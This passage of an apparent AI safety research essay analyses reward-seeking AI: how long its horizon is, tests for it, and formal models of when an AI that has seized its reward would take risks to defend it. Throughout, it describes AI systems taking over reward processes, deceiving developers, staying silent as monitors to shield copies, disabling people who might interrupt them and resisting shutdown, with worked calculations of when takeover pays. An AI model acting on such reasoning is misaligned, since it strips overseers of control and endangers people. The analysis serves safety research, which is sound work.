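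Weighing these arguments, the two LessWrong researchers tentatively give 55% to on-episode reward-seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goals, and 20% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that don't. These figures are for AI systems deployed in the near future and assume that a system is one of these three types. They are judgements rather than results from a model or an experiment, and they don't measure how likely an AI is to be a reward-seeker in the first place.

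The researchers favour the on-episode type because they expect near-future models to be poor at goal-guarding, think models' ideas of themselves are malleable, and expect some interaction between episodes in training. Hao and Ho's results support the claim about malleability. The expected interaction is more doubtful, because it depends on copies that work together being scored separately. Alibaba's main agents and sub-agents share one result, so neither loses anything by helping the other, and training of that kind doesn't push a model to ignore its copies.

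The researchers also see an opposing effect, because a goal-guarding model is more likely to pass a developer's tests and so be deployed. By their figures, a developer who knew only that a model was a reward-seeker should give nearly even odds that it cares about more than the current episode.

### Offering the model control of its reward

The most direct test would be for developers to truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An on-episode reward-seeker should accept, even if it realises that the developers will then refuse to deploy it, because that loss falls outside the episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker may decline because it has later reward to lose, and a deployment influence seeker has even more reason to decline.

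A model that accepts the offer wants something the developers did not intend, and its horizon is probably short. A refusal is much harder to interpret, because the model might have no interest in reward, have a long horizon, or not believe the offer. Redwood Research notes that a model has little reason to trust that developers won't interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and then train against what it did. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the blog post that accompanied their paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments can't measure reward-seeking reliably if they only tell a model something in its prompt, because the model may not believe it. They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training.

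Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train models to be credulous, though neither is sure to work. Training a model not to accept the offer could make matters worse. The model might learn only that such offers are false, or training might replace an on-episode reward-seeker with a deployment influence seeker, which would hide its aims. Redwood Research adds that a model might avoid revealing itself even if it had sought only reward throughout training. For the model, being removed by a developer's decision may differ little from being removed by a low reward.

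Carlsmith also points out that developers know what to offer an on-episode reward-seeker but not what a schemer wants, and that anything they can safely provide may be worth less to the schemer than continuing to wait.

A variant of the test could measure the model's time horizon. Developers could give the container a known chance of resetting each day and offer the model an action that removes this risk but might end the reward at once. The largest chance of ending the reward that the model accepted would be its p_max. But the result would be meaningful only if the model believed that the container would otherwise run for as long as the developers said, and that claim is harder to make credible than a single offer of reward.

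### Watching for sacrifices

Developers can instead look for cases where a model gives up reward now so that later copies get more. Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* proposes training models on episodes of different lengths, before they understand their own situation, then testing whether they would give up some gold coins now for more later. This would show how a model's learned horizon depends on episode length, which nobody can work out from the training code alone.

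Monitoring is a natural setting for testing models that do understand their situation. A developer asks one copy of the model to check another's work for misbehaviour. An on-episode reward-seeker should report what it finds, because it is rewarded for good monitoring and has no stake in the other copy. A deployment influence seeker might stay silent, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also stay silent, to protect the reward of other copies.

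A clear sacrifice would be informative, but its absence would not be, because a model that guards its goals will make no sacrifice while it thinks it is being trained or evaluated. The most capable long-horizon models would therefore look just like on-episode reward-seekers. The test can also wrongly suggest that a model has a long horizon. A model might stay silent because it failed to notice the misbehaviour, or help a copy because training made it generally helpful. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents sometimes gave up immediate reward even though their discount factor, γ = 0, gave no weight to anything beyond the current step.

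### Asking about time preferences

Asking models to choose between money now and money later is much easier, and several groups have done it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) offered models either $1,000 immediately or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the paper estimated the sum that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000, and used these estimates to plot how the value of money fell with time.

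GPT-4o's curve was close to hyperbolic, meaning that value after a delay t is proportional to 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. An exponential curve, which has a constant discount factor γ, fitted poorly. Larger models were generally closer to hyperbolic. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone can't establish that, because a hyperbola with a large k can fall faster over five years than an exponential curve with a γ near 1. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

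*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated k itself with a standard 27-choice questionnaire. Language models had values below 0.005 per day, between a third and an eighth of the human figure of about 0.013. At the human rate, a sum of money loses half its value when it is delayed by 77 days. At 0.005, that takes a delay of 200 days. Taken literally, the models' answers would imply a horizon of months or years, far longer than any published training episode.

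There are good reasons not to take them literally. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the ten-year sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only frontier models, including the Claude family, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose coherently at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the basic pattern of waiting more often when the extra money was greater or the delay shorter.

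Frontier models may therefore be coherent enough to have a measurable time preference, but their answers could describe somebody else's. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had just chosen between a few cents sooner and 20 cents in four weeks said that it had no preference of its own and had answered by estimating how impatient a typical person would be. Models often misdescribe their own reasoning, so this explanation may be wrong, but it is at least as plausible as the model actually wanting the money.

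The prompt can also set the apparent horizon. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a repeated game in which language-model agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other. Most of the models, especially those designed for reasoning, cooperated more when the game's discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. They could adopt whatever horizon the game called for, so their choices reveal little about the horizon they would use without instructions.

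Looking inside the model could eventually help. Rios-Sialer and colleagues read the preference for sooner or later outcomes from the internal activity of the 4-billion-parameter model with 99% accuracy. By adding a signal to that activity, they more than tripled the model's odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one. They tested this only on simple choices, and it is unknown whether the same signal would govern what a model did with its own reward.

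Even sincere answers may not predict what a model does when its goals conflict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used 15 tests to measure how much three models valued their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games about shared resources. Estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others, which suggests that developers would learn more from watching behaviour than from questionnaires. The tests did not cover time preferences, so this evidence is indirect.

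The method Abels and colleagues applied to the games would be useful for studying horizons because it estimates a discount factor separately from the chance that a model plans only one step ahead. A model might ignore next year's reward because it doesn't care about it or because it doesn't plan that far ahead, and only in the second case would better planning lead it to start defending its reward. But their games last at most five rounds, which is too short to distinguish a model that cares about one long episode from one that cares about every episode after it.

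## An AI that cares about one episode, before and after the episode ends

An on-episode reward-seeker should be the easiest kind to predict, because nothing after its current episode matters to it. Most of its behaviour depends on how long it would take to gain control of its reward and how much of the episode would then be left.

### Whether taking control can pay off in time

Seizing the reward mechanism only makes sense for this AI if it can finish before the episode's reward is settled. Redwood Research therefore treats episode length as a key question for takeover risk, specifically how long the AI believes the episode is at a moment when it also has dangerous tools. If the AI's job is to build a single training environment that a grader scores the same afternoon, it is unlikely to be able to disempower anyone irreversibly by then. But if the AI regards a whole deployment, such as a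 year of running a company's research, as one episode with one score, it would have time for a takeover that needs six months.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly contrasts telling one AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with dividing that work among many sub-agents, each told to improve one aspect of training with a small part of the budget. Far fewer actions count towards a sub-agent's own score, and it doesn't care about any others. But the division only helps if each sub-agent gets its own score, and Alibaba's sub-agents don't.

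Short episodes are much less of an obstacle to smaller seizures of control. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that wants the reward used in training to be high. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that reward, which might take minutes, it would do so even if its code still failed the tests and the log still showed a low score. Redwood Research expects developers to notice such attempts at first, because the AI has only the current episode to act in and may not care what happens after it has rewarded itself.

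### Why so modest a goal might lead to a takeover

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra used a story about an AI called Alex to argue that a reward-seeker would eventually prefer force. A company called Magma trains Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and takes only the most obvious precautions. While Magma's staff are firmly in control, Alex gets the most reward by giving them roughly what they want and deceiving them when that increases its reward. Magma then deploys a huge number of copies to do research. The copies work much faster than people, and the staff soon understand little of what is going on. They end up basing Alex's rewards on crude impressions, such as whether profits are rising.

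People can't give Alex the maximum reward all the time, partly because they make mistakes and partly because training only works if better work earns more. If Alex controlled the rewards, it could get the maximum every time. A successful takeover would therefore always earn Alex more than cooperating, so an attempt is worth the risk once it is likely enough to succeed. If cooperation earns 0.8 of the maximum on average and a failed takeover earns nothing, Alex should attempt a takeover when its chance of success passes 80%.

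Cotra thinks this holds for most interpretations of "reward". If Alex cares about a number in a datacentre, it can seize the building, edit the number and keep out anyone who wants to enter a very negative one. If it wants certain people to enter a high number, it can take them hostage and fight off their rescuers. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it can show them fake logs. In the first two cases, Alex has to defend what it has seized, and Cotra writes that a successful Alex could keep its rewards high indefinitely.

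The story's set-up doesn't support the claim that Alex would defend its reward indefinitely. Magma trains Alex on the sum of rewards up to the end of the current episode. If Alex has learned exactly that goal, it has a reason to hold the datacentre only until the episode ends.

Training may not leave the AI's goal confined to one episode. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes the events leading up to Alex's takeover as a ratchet. Magma catches some misbehaviour and trains against it, but this makes the AI more patient or harder to catch.

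Taking over the world still seems an absurdly large project for an AI that only wants a good score, especially as developers could just give it the score. Redwood Research shares some of this doubt, but argues that force may be more reliable than trusting people, who are unpredictable and would be living through a chaotic shift in the balance of power. A takeover might also take less effort than it seems. If earlier AIs have filled a project with work that only looks good, its developers may have little idea what is happening, and an AI could disempower them by steering the project without their noticing.

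*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* turns this into a comparison of two probabilities. Suppose developers find that Alex would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. They give it a reward of 1 at the end of every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Alex has a reason to take over only if its chance of success is higher than about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will give it the reward. It needs a 98.9% chance of success if it is 99.9% confident in them, but only 69% if it is 70% confident.

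Such an arrangement can't last forever, because a vastly more capable AI could be almost certain of winning, while no AI can be certain that people will keep their word. The arrangement could also break down early if Alex overestimates its chances, as current models often do with tasks that are too hard for them. Or Alex might doubt that the developers ever kept their word, since they could have planted its memory of them doing so.

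The argument from reliability is weaker for an on-episode reward-seeker than for most AIs, because such an AI only has to trust people to give it one reward, at the end of the current task. Trusting a developer who has rewarded the last 10,000 tasks to reward the next one is easier than trusting all future developers for a century. Redwood Research also thinks mistrust is especially likely in AIs that care about some long-term notion of fitness. A short episode doesn't remove the danger, though, because an AI that cares only about its score will take even a very small gain in reliability if it can get one before the episode ends. Redwood Research concludes that an AI with such motives that could easily take over would be at high risk of doing so, but has some doubt that AIs this capable would still have those motives.

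### Guarding hourly reward until a fixed endpoint

Suppose the AI has succeeded. As in the numerical example, it gets 1 unit of reward per hour and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of losing its reward for good. Its episode ends at a fixed time, so each remaining hour has a weight of 1 and every later hour has a weight of 0. If it does nothing, its expected reward with n hours left is

1 + 0.9999 + 0.9999² + ... + 0.9999^(n−1) = 10,000 × (1 − 0.9999^n)

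With 100 hours left, this comes to about 99.5 out of a possible 100. Removing the hazard could gain the AI only half a unit, so it would accept at most about a 0.5% risk of ruin to do so. With one hour left, the reward for that hour is already certain, so the AI would accept no risk.

| Hours left | Expected reward if the AI does nothing | Largest acceptable risk (p_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (one year) | 5,836 | 33% |
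| 1,000 | 952 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 99.5 | 0.49% |
| 10 | 9.9955 | 0.045% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For episodes of up to a few hundred hours, p_max is close to (n − 1)/20,000, so it roughly halves whenever the time left halves. An AI that discounts the future at a constant rate does not show this decline, because its horizon moves forward with it.

The decline means that the AI's riskiest defensive actions should come early. If it turns down a gamble with 100 hours left, it will turn down the same gamble at every later hour, though it may still act if a safer option appears. It also becomes less willing to give up reward for precautions that carry no risk. With 100 hours left, removing the hazard is worth about half an hour's reward, and the AI would give up a full hour's reward for it only with more than 142 hours (about six days) left. An AI with a fixed endpoint therefore does less to defend its reward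 as the end approaches, because it has less left to protect.

If the AI is unsure when the episode ends, its p_max depends mostly on the longer possibility. Suppose it thinks that 10 hours and 1,000 hours are equally likely. Its p_max is then 4.8%, almost the same as if it were sure of 1,000 hours, because nearly all the reward it could lose is in the longer episode. A developer who wants the AI to behave as though its episode were short has to make it nearly certain that the episode is short.

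Even with two hours left, though, the AI would disable everyone who might interrupt it if doing so had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of making it lose the reward.

### Guarding a single reward at the end

Developers usually give a language model one score at the end of the episode, so an AI that has seized the grading process benefits only if it still controls the process when the score is recorded. If that is 100 hours away, the chance of losing control first is about 1%, which is also the AI's p_max. This is twice the figure for hourly reward because the whole reward depends on having control at the end. But the AI has a reason to finish early, since submitting its work and having the score recorded now would reduce this risk to almost nothing.

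What the AI does next depends on what exactly it values. If it wants a high number in the log, it has nothing left to guard once the number is recorded and nobody can change it. If it values the reward that training uses, it has to protect the number until the next update. If the batch of attempts for that update takes another six hours to fill, the AI's p_max is 0.06% at the start of the wait and 0 at the end. After the update, developers might discover the fraud and revert to an earlier version of the model. An AI that minded this would care about its influence on later models, so it would not be a pure on-episode reward-seeker.

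### Rewards that people can revise

The AI can stop guarding its reward only if the reward won't change later. In a discussion under the Alex story, Cotra described how it could change. Suppose Magma rewards an action, then learns months later that the action was worse than it looked. The naive response is to change the reward and run the training update again. If Magma does this routinely, training will favour actions whose rewards are high after all the edits, however late the edits come.

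Cotra sees a benefit in developers correcting rewards later, because Alex has less reason to fool the person in front of it if someone else may check more carefully afterwards. But caring about the corrected rewards would also lead Alex to accept a run of low ones if it ended up in control of the datacentre, where it could rewrite them. Cotra thinks developers would make such corrections more or less by default. Using later information helps teach long-range planning, and it needn't slow training, because developers can reward the model at once with their best guess and correct it afterwards. One reader inferred that Alex might care about outcomes months ahead, and thought this was fairly close to what a major danger would require.

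In another exchange, a reader objected that Alex would care about edits only if it valued reward for its own sake. If it had instead learned to value something like not hurting people, it would not care about a change to an old record. Cotra replied that Alex could also care about something that follows from reward, such as having more copies of itself. Training on the edited reward might strengthen either motive. The reader accepted that this would lengthen Alex's horizon, but was not convinced that its goal would be anything worse than a long-term version of making people smile. The objection does not apply to a reward-seeker, which values reward for its own sake by definition.

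Cotra also pointed out that developers can have this effect without changing a stored reward. If they discover a bad action late and train the model against it, they in effect revise the reward for that action. A company that never edits its records may therefore still teach a model that an episode's reward can change after the episode ends.

In the numerical example, suppose the AI has received 1 unit for a one-hour task and can earn nothing more, but cares about the record's final value. Each hour, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody revises it to zero. The AI's p_max is now the chance that a revision ever happens. That is 58% if the record stays open for a year and 99.98% if it stays open for ten years, and it approaches 100% if the record never closes. An AI with a whole year of hourly reward ahead of it has a p_max of only 33%. A very short episode can therefore produce a very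 strong drive to defend the record. Carlsmith's model that guards its database for as long as the database exists is an example.

That calculation assumes that people stay equally interested in old episodes. If the chance of a revision halved every month, the chance of one ever happening would be about 10%. The AI might also find a way to make the record impossible to change, and it would then have no more reason to act than if its reward had been final from the start.

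Training can directly teach a model to care about edits only if they happen before training ends. If the model also cares about later edits, its goal has generalised beyond anything training rewarded. Carlsmith warns that goals can generalise this way. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some humans try to influence what happens a trillion years from now. "The final figure" is also a simpler goal than "the figure after six months", so a model that cares about edits at all may well care about every future edit.

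### Postponing the end of the episode

An AI that cares only about one episode might try to change when that episode ends. Definitions of an episode don't rule this out. Carlsmith finds that they mostly describe it as the set of states between an initial and a terminal state, without saying how those states are chosen. If an episode lasts until a user closes the session, an AI that controls the machine may be able to keep the session open.

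An AI with hourly reward would take much more risk if it could extend its episode. With one hour left, it would accept no risk to remove the hazard. But extending the episode by 100 hours would raise its expected reward from 1 to about 100.5, so it would accept up to a 99% chance of immediately losing everything to get the extension. Shortly before the new endpoint, it would face the same choice again. If it could always get another extension, its endpoint would not be fixed, and it would have a reason to defend itself for as long as extensions were available.

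A single score with a maximum removes most of this incentive. Once the AI can secure the maximum, a longer episode adds no reward and gives people more time to interfere, lowering the expected score by 0.01% for each hour of delay. The AI would prolong the episode only if it expected a low score and needed more time to raise it. Redwood Research expects some brazen behaviour in that situation, as a short-sighted reward-seeker tries to rescue a failing attempt.

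What the AI counts as the end of the episode also matters. It might have learned to want reward until the session closes, or until a certain time has passed. If sessions in training always close on schedule, developers will not find out which goal the AI has until it can keep a session open.

### What the AI does when no reward is coming

An AI may keep running after its episode ends, or run in a deployment where developers no longer train it and no process computes a reward. Its time horizon doesn't determine what it does in either case. Redwood Research thinks how reward-seekers would behave here is quite unclear, possibly even to the AI itself.

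The AI might act as though it were still in training, doing whatever would score best there, however strong the evidence to the contrary. Redwood Research calls this conditioning on being in training. It has an advantage in training because an AI that doesn't do it may slack off whenever it mistakes a training episode for real use. But that advantage may be small if no training episode ever looks as convincing as a real deployment. After a takeover, an AI that conditions on being in training might even go back to its assigned task, because it cares only about the scenario in which its answer will still be graded.

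Other motives might take over instead. If the AI doesn't condition, its desire for reward weakens as it becomes more confident that it is not in training. Suppose reward accounts for nine tenths of its motivation when it is certain it is in training. If it then puts the chance of being in training at 1%, its desire for reward is less than a tenth as strong as its other motives combined. Even minor motives would then matter a great deal. Some genuine helpfulness could make the AI behave better than it did in training, while a slight desire for long-term power could make it behave much worse.

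The AI might also stop to think about what it wants. Redwood Research expects the results to be hard to predict, since "reward" is a poor guide to a situation such as having full control of the reward process. One reader of the Alex story had a broader doubt about such predictions, arguing that an agent trained on episodes may well maximise reward in similar episodes, but that it is much less clear it will do so elsewhere. The reader gave a 10% chance that Alex's behaviour would converge on some kind of catastrophe, 30% that it would be unstable and include catastrophes, 30% that it would be unstable and seriously bad but not catastrophic, and 30% that it would be basically fine. The reader called these quick guesses and expected a few hours' thought to change them.

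Finally, a person or an automatic scheduler might give the AI another task, starting a new episode in which it has the same motive and a new score to protect. With hourly reward and one 100-hour episode after another, its p_max would rise to 0.5% at the start of each episode and fall to zero by the end. It could go on taking precautions for years without ever accepting a risk above 0.5%, and an observer might mistake it for an AI with a long horizon. But an on-episode reward-seeker has no reason to arrange its own next task, unless it expects some future power to reward it for doing so. The next episode may therefore never begin if the AI has disabled the people who used to assign its tasks.

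## An AI that discounts the future at a constant rate

An AI with a constant hourly discount factor γ always values a reward one hour away at γ times the same reward now, whether it took control of its reward yesterday or ten years ago. It therefore has no last hour to plan for. Theorists usually assume this kind of discounting, and it is natural to expect it from training on a task with no end, such as controlling a building's cooling. It is less clear that a language model would acquire it, since most language models train on episodes that end.

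### What a seized reward is worth

In the numerical example, the AI gets 1 unit of reward per hour and has a chance h = 1/10,000 each hour of losing it for good. Let V be the value of everything it expects to receive from now on. This hour's unit is certain. With probability 1 − h, the AI still controls its reward an hour later. It is then in exactly the position it is in now, so its future is again worth V. Discounting that by one hour gives V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, and therefore

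V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With no hazard, V is 1/(1 − γ). An action that removes the hazard but has a probability p of ruin is worth (1 − p)/(1 − γ), so the largest risk worth taking is

p_max = 1 − V(h)/V(0) = γh/(1 − γ + γh)

| γ per hour | Effective horizon | V with the hazard | V without it | p_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 9.99 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 4 days | 99.0 | 100 | 1.0% |
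| 0.999 | 6 weeks | 909 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 14 months | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.999999 | 114 years | 9,901 | 1,000,000 | 99% |

The AI accepts a 50% risk when its effective horizon is about as long as the time it expects to keep its reward if it does nothing (10,000 hours here). A short horizon is therefore reassuring only if the AI is unlikely to lose its reward soon. If engineers start searching for the tampering, with a 1% chance of finding it each hour, the AI with a four-day horizon also accepts a risk of about 50%.

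A horizon of 100 hours produces a drive twice as strong as a fixed endpoint 100 hours away does, because the average delay of the rewards that the AI counts is 99 hours instead of 49.5. For the fixed endpoint, p_max was 0.49%.

Suppose the AI has cut its hazard to one in a million per hour. With a four-day horizon, p_max, the largest risk it would accept to remove the remaining hazard, falls to about 1 in 10,000, so few further precautions will be safe enough to take. With a 114-year horizon, p_max is still 50%.

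In the formula for V, γ and 1 − h appear only as a product, so impatience and danger reduce the value of the future in the same way. The AI can reduce the danger but not its impatience. If an AI discounts only because it expects somebody to switch it off, removing that danger also removes its reason to discount, and it moves towards the limit γ = 1.

### When γ counts seconds or updates

These results all depend on γ applying once an hour. If it applies once a second, an AI with γ = 0.99 accepts a risk of at most about 1 in 360,000 to remove the same hazard. If it applies once a day, the AI accepts a risk of up to 19%, about 70,000 times as high. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a discount factor of 0.99 about how hard an AI would defend its reward unless we also know how often the discount applies.

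A developer who changes the length of a step must also change γ to keep the horizon constant in clock time. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) converts γ by raising it to the power of the new step length, measured in old steps. An hourly γ of 0.99 becomes 0.9999972 per second. If the developer shortens the steps without changing γ, the agent looks less far ahead in clock time.

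*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to a simulated rotating detonation engine. It fixes the horizon T in simulation time and sets γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between decisions. In one set-up, Δt is 10 time units and T is 100, so γ is 0.9. A shorter Δt makes learning harder, because more actions fall within the horizon and any of them could have led to a given reward. Developers therefore have a practical reason not to combine very fast decisions with a very long horizon.

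An AI might also discount once per update of its weights. If updates come six hours apart, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 25 days and a p_max of about 5.6%. But an AI that has seized its training process may be able to stop the updates, and further delay would then no longer reduce the value of a reward. This is speculative, since nobody knows what unit of time a trained model would use for discounting, but it shows that the horizon in days could change after a takeover even if γ and the step length were known beforehand.

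### A window that moves with the agent

Under constant discounting, p_max stays the same over time, whereas an AI with a fixed endpoint accepts less risk as the endpoint approaches. A year after seizing its reward, the AI with γ = 0.99 per hour will still accept a 1% risk to remove a hazard of 1 in 10,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the stretch of future that holds all but a small share ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, its length is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up, whatever the current time. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, that is 459 hours, or about 19 days.

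This is enough to produce indefinite defence. Suppose the AI can't remove the hazard permanently, but can cancel it for an hour at a time by giving up a share c of that hour's reward to guard against it. Guarding in every hour is worth (1 − c)/(1 − γ), which beats doing nothing whenever c is below p_max. An AI with a four-day horizon would therefore give up to nearly 1% of its reward every hour, indefinitely. One with a 114-year horizon would give up to 99%. The AI with the shorter horizon can keep guarding for centuries, although it always gives little weight to anything more than a few weeks away.

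The same AI can badly neglect slow threats. Suppose it has removed the hourly hazard and then learns that people will cut off its reward in 1,000 hours. The lost reward is worth 0.99^1000 × 100, or about 0.004 units, so the AI would not give up 20 seconds of reward to prevent the cut-off. If the cut-off were 100 hours away, the loss would be worth 37 units.

Whether this helps the people depends on how much warning the AI needs. If the only defence means giving up one unit of reward and has to start 500 hours ahead, the AI will turn it down, because the defence is worth only 0.66 units at that point. It would give up the unit once the threat was 458 hours away, but by then it would be too late. If the AI could stop the cut-off with a day's work, it would lose nothing by having waited. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every effective horizon, some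 task needs a longer one.

The AI's neglect doesn't come from changing its mind, because an agent that discounts at a constant rate never abandons its own plans. Strotz showed in 1955 that this is true of no other kind of discounting that depends only on how far away a reward is. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends this result to discounting that changes as the agent ages. It also gives an example in which an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on towards 1. An agent that counts the next two steps equally and ignores the rest always prefers to wait one more step for a slightly larger reward, so it waits for ever and receives nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 waits eight or nine steps (the two are exactly tied) and then collects.

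*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports simulations in which agents that discounted at a constant rate were time-consistent at every discount factor γ tested. An agent that used another kind of discounting put off collecting a delayed reward at every step.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent also has a time window with a hard cutoff. If the best way to protect its reward became slightly safer every day, such an agent might keep putting off the precaution until it lost the reward. An AI with constant discounting would eventually decide that the next improvement was not worth another day of risk.

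### Protection that costs nothing

Discounting makes defence less valuable, but it never makes defence harmful. The gain from removing the hazard is

V(0) − V(h) = γh/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γh))

which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. Even at γ = 0.01 per hour, the AI gains about a millionth of a unit. If protection is completely free, it prefers to have it. Only at γ = 0 exactly does the gain vanish, and the AI is then indifferent, so any other motive it has could still lead it to defend itself.

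An impatient AI therefore stops defending its reward only if something besides its impatience makes it stop. It might have a fixed endpoint or be indifferent to what happens next, but most often the reason is that defending the reward means giving something up.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) includes such a penalty. The AI gets a steady reward, faces a fixed chance at each step that people will shut it down, and can "confront" them at any time. Confrontation always succeeds, but the AI loses that step's reward and a further C units. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 units and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the AI confronts unless C is more than about 49.

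With the numerical example's hazard of 1 in 10,000, the same AI would not confront even at C = 0, because cooperating is worth 99.02 units and confronting is worth 99. Safety is worth 0.98 units to the AI, but to get it the AI must give up an hour's reward, which is 1 unit. At C = 0, Saklakov's equations give a break-even discount factor of 1/(1 + √h), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 101 hours for this hazard and 11 hours for a hazard of 1%.

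The result gives some support to the idea of an AI that "bricks" itself in a reward loop. If the AI has to run the loop itself and can't do anything else while doing so, defending the loop interrupts its reward. With γ = 0.99, it would spend up to 58 minutes removing the hazard. This passivity is fragile, because a capable AI could probably automate the loop or leave it to a copy, and then defend it while losing almost no reward.

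Saklakov's model assumes that takeovers never fail, whereas the risk of failure is the main deterrent in the numerical example. The model also fixes the chance of shutdown in advance, although Saklakov goes on to consider how people would respond. If the AI loses nothing by confronting them, rational people who foresee this will try to shut it down first, and there is no stable peace. Their attempts would raise the chance of shutdown, which would give the AI more incentive to act.

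### Thornley's theorem on patience and shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a link between patience and resistance to shutdown without assuming a constant discount factor. The agent has a shutdown button that people may press, and a number represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. The theorem makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences. First, its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Second, it is indifferent between two histories if they have the same numbers at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. Third, for any two prospects, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, which Thornley calls Completeness. Fourth, its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

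Patience means a willingness to trade between an earlier step and a later one. In a particular situation, the agent would give up e units at the earlier step to gain ke units at the later one, and would refuse e extra units at the earlier step if this cost it le units later. The theorem concludes that in every such situation, at least one of two things is true:

- The agent would rather give up e units early and get the later gain than keep the e units and have somebody press the button before the later step.
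- The agent would rather have somebody press the button than take e extra units early and suffer the later loss.

In other words, it will pay to prevent the pressing of the button or to cause it.

The proof has three cases because, by Completeness, the agent either prefers carrying on as before to shutdown, prefers shutdown, or is indifferent. If it prefers carrying on, it likes the patient trade even more, so by transitivity it prefers the trade to shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning in reverse gives the other conclusion. If it is indifferent, both conclusions hold. A more patient agent needs smaller k and l, so it will give up more at the earlier step for the same later gain.

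Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now. If it also doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after one more step without any discoveries, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent shutdown before the next step. If it discounts at a constant rate and values all facts equally, preferring the 101 facts requires only γ > 0.495 per step. Nearly any useful agent would meet that condition. Each action starts a new timestep, and Thornley remarks that an agent with no patience at all would appear to be flailing wildly.

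For an AI that gets 1 unit of reward per hour, the theorem gives a weaker result than the formula for V. At γ = 0.99, the AI would give up 0.98 units this hour to get 1 unit next hour instead of nothing, so by the theorem it would give up as much to stop people shutting it down in between. By the formula, it would give up all of this hour's reward, because its later rewards are worth 99 units. The theorem also covers agents with less regular preferences, but it concerns only how much an agent would be willing to give up. Thornley suggests training impatient agents as a possible remedy, though this would make them less useful, and says the key question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the button requires an agent to give up more than it is willing to.

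Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that such arguments leave out the effect of asking the agent to shut down. Thorstad is responding to another of Thornley's theorems, under which an agent that prefers to keep running reliably tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do serious harm. An agent that cares about what people want may also see defying the request as bad in itself.

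The objection can be extended to the theorem on patience, because an agent that minds having defied a request might not be indifferent between two histories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown. Thornley answers that training might produce only an aversion to the tricks that developers penalised, or one too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad's reply works best for an agent with some concern for people. A pure reward-seeker that has already seized control of its reward has no such concern. Harm to people doesn't lower its reward, and it would treat a request to shut down mainly as evidence that the hazard has gone up.

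One could also build an agent that violates Completeness. Thorstad describes work in which Cullen and colleagues, following a proposal by Thornley, trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. A reward-seeker with such preferences would not prefer ten years of reward to ten hours, so it would have no reason to prolong its control. In small grid worlds, the trained agents scored close to the maximum on the researchers' measures, which compare an agent only with others whose game lasts as long.

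Thorstad objects that this hides a large drawback. In one grid, the game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while Cullen and colleagues' agent chooses at random between the short and long games, no matter how many coins the long one offers.

### Discount rates and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses the broader question of how many possible goals make it best to stay alive and keep options open. It defines the power of a state as the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. Turner later argued that reward is not the optimization target.

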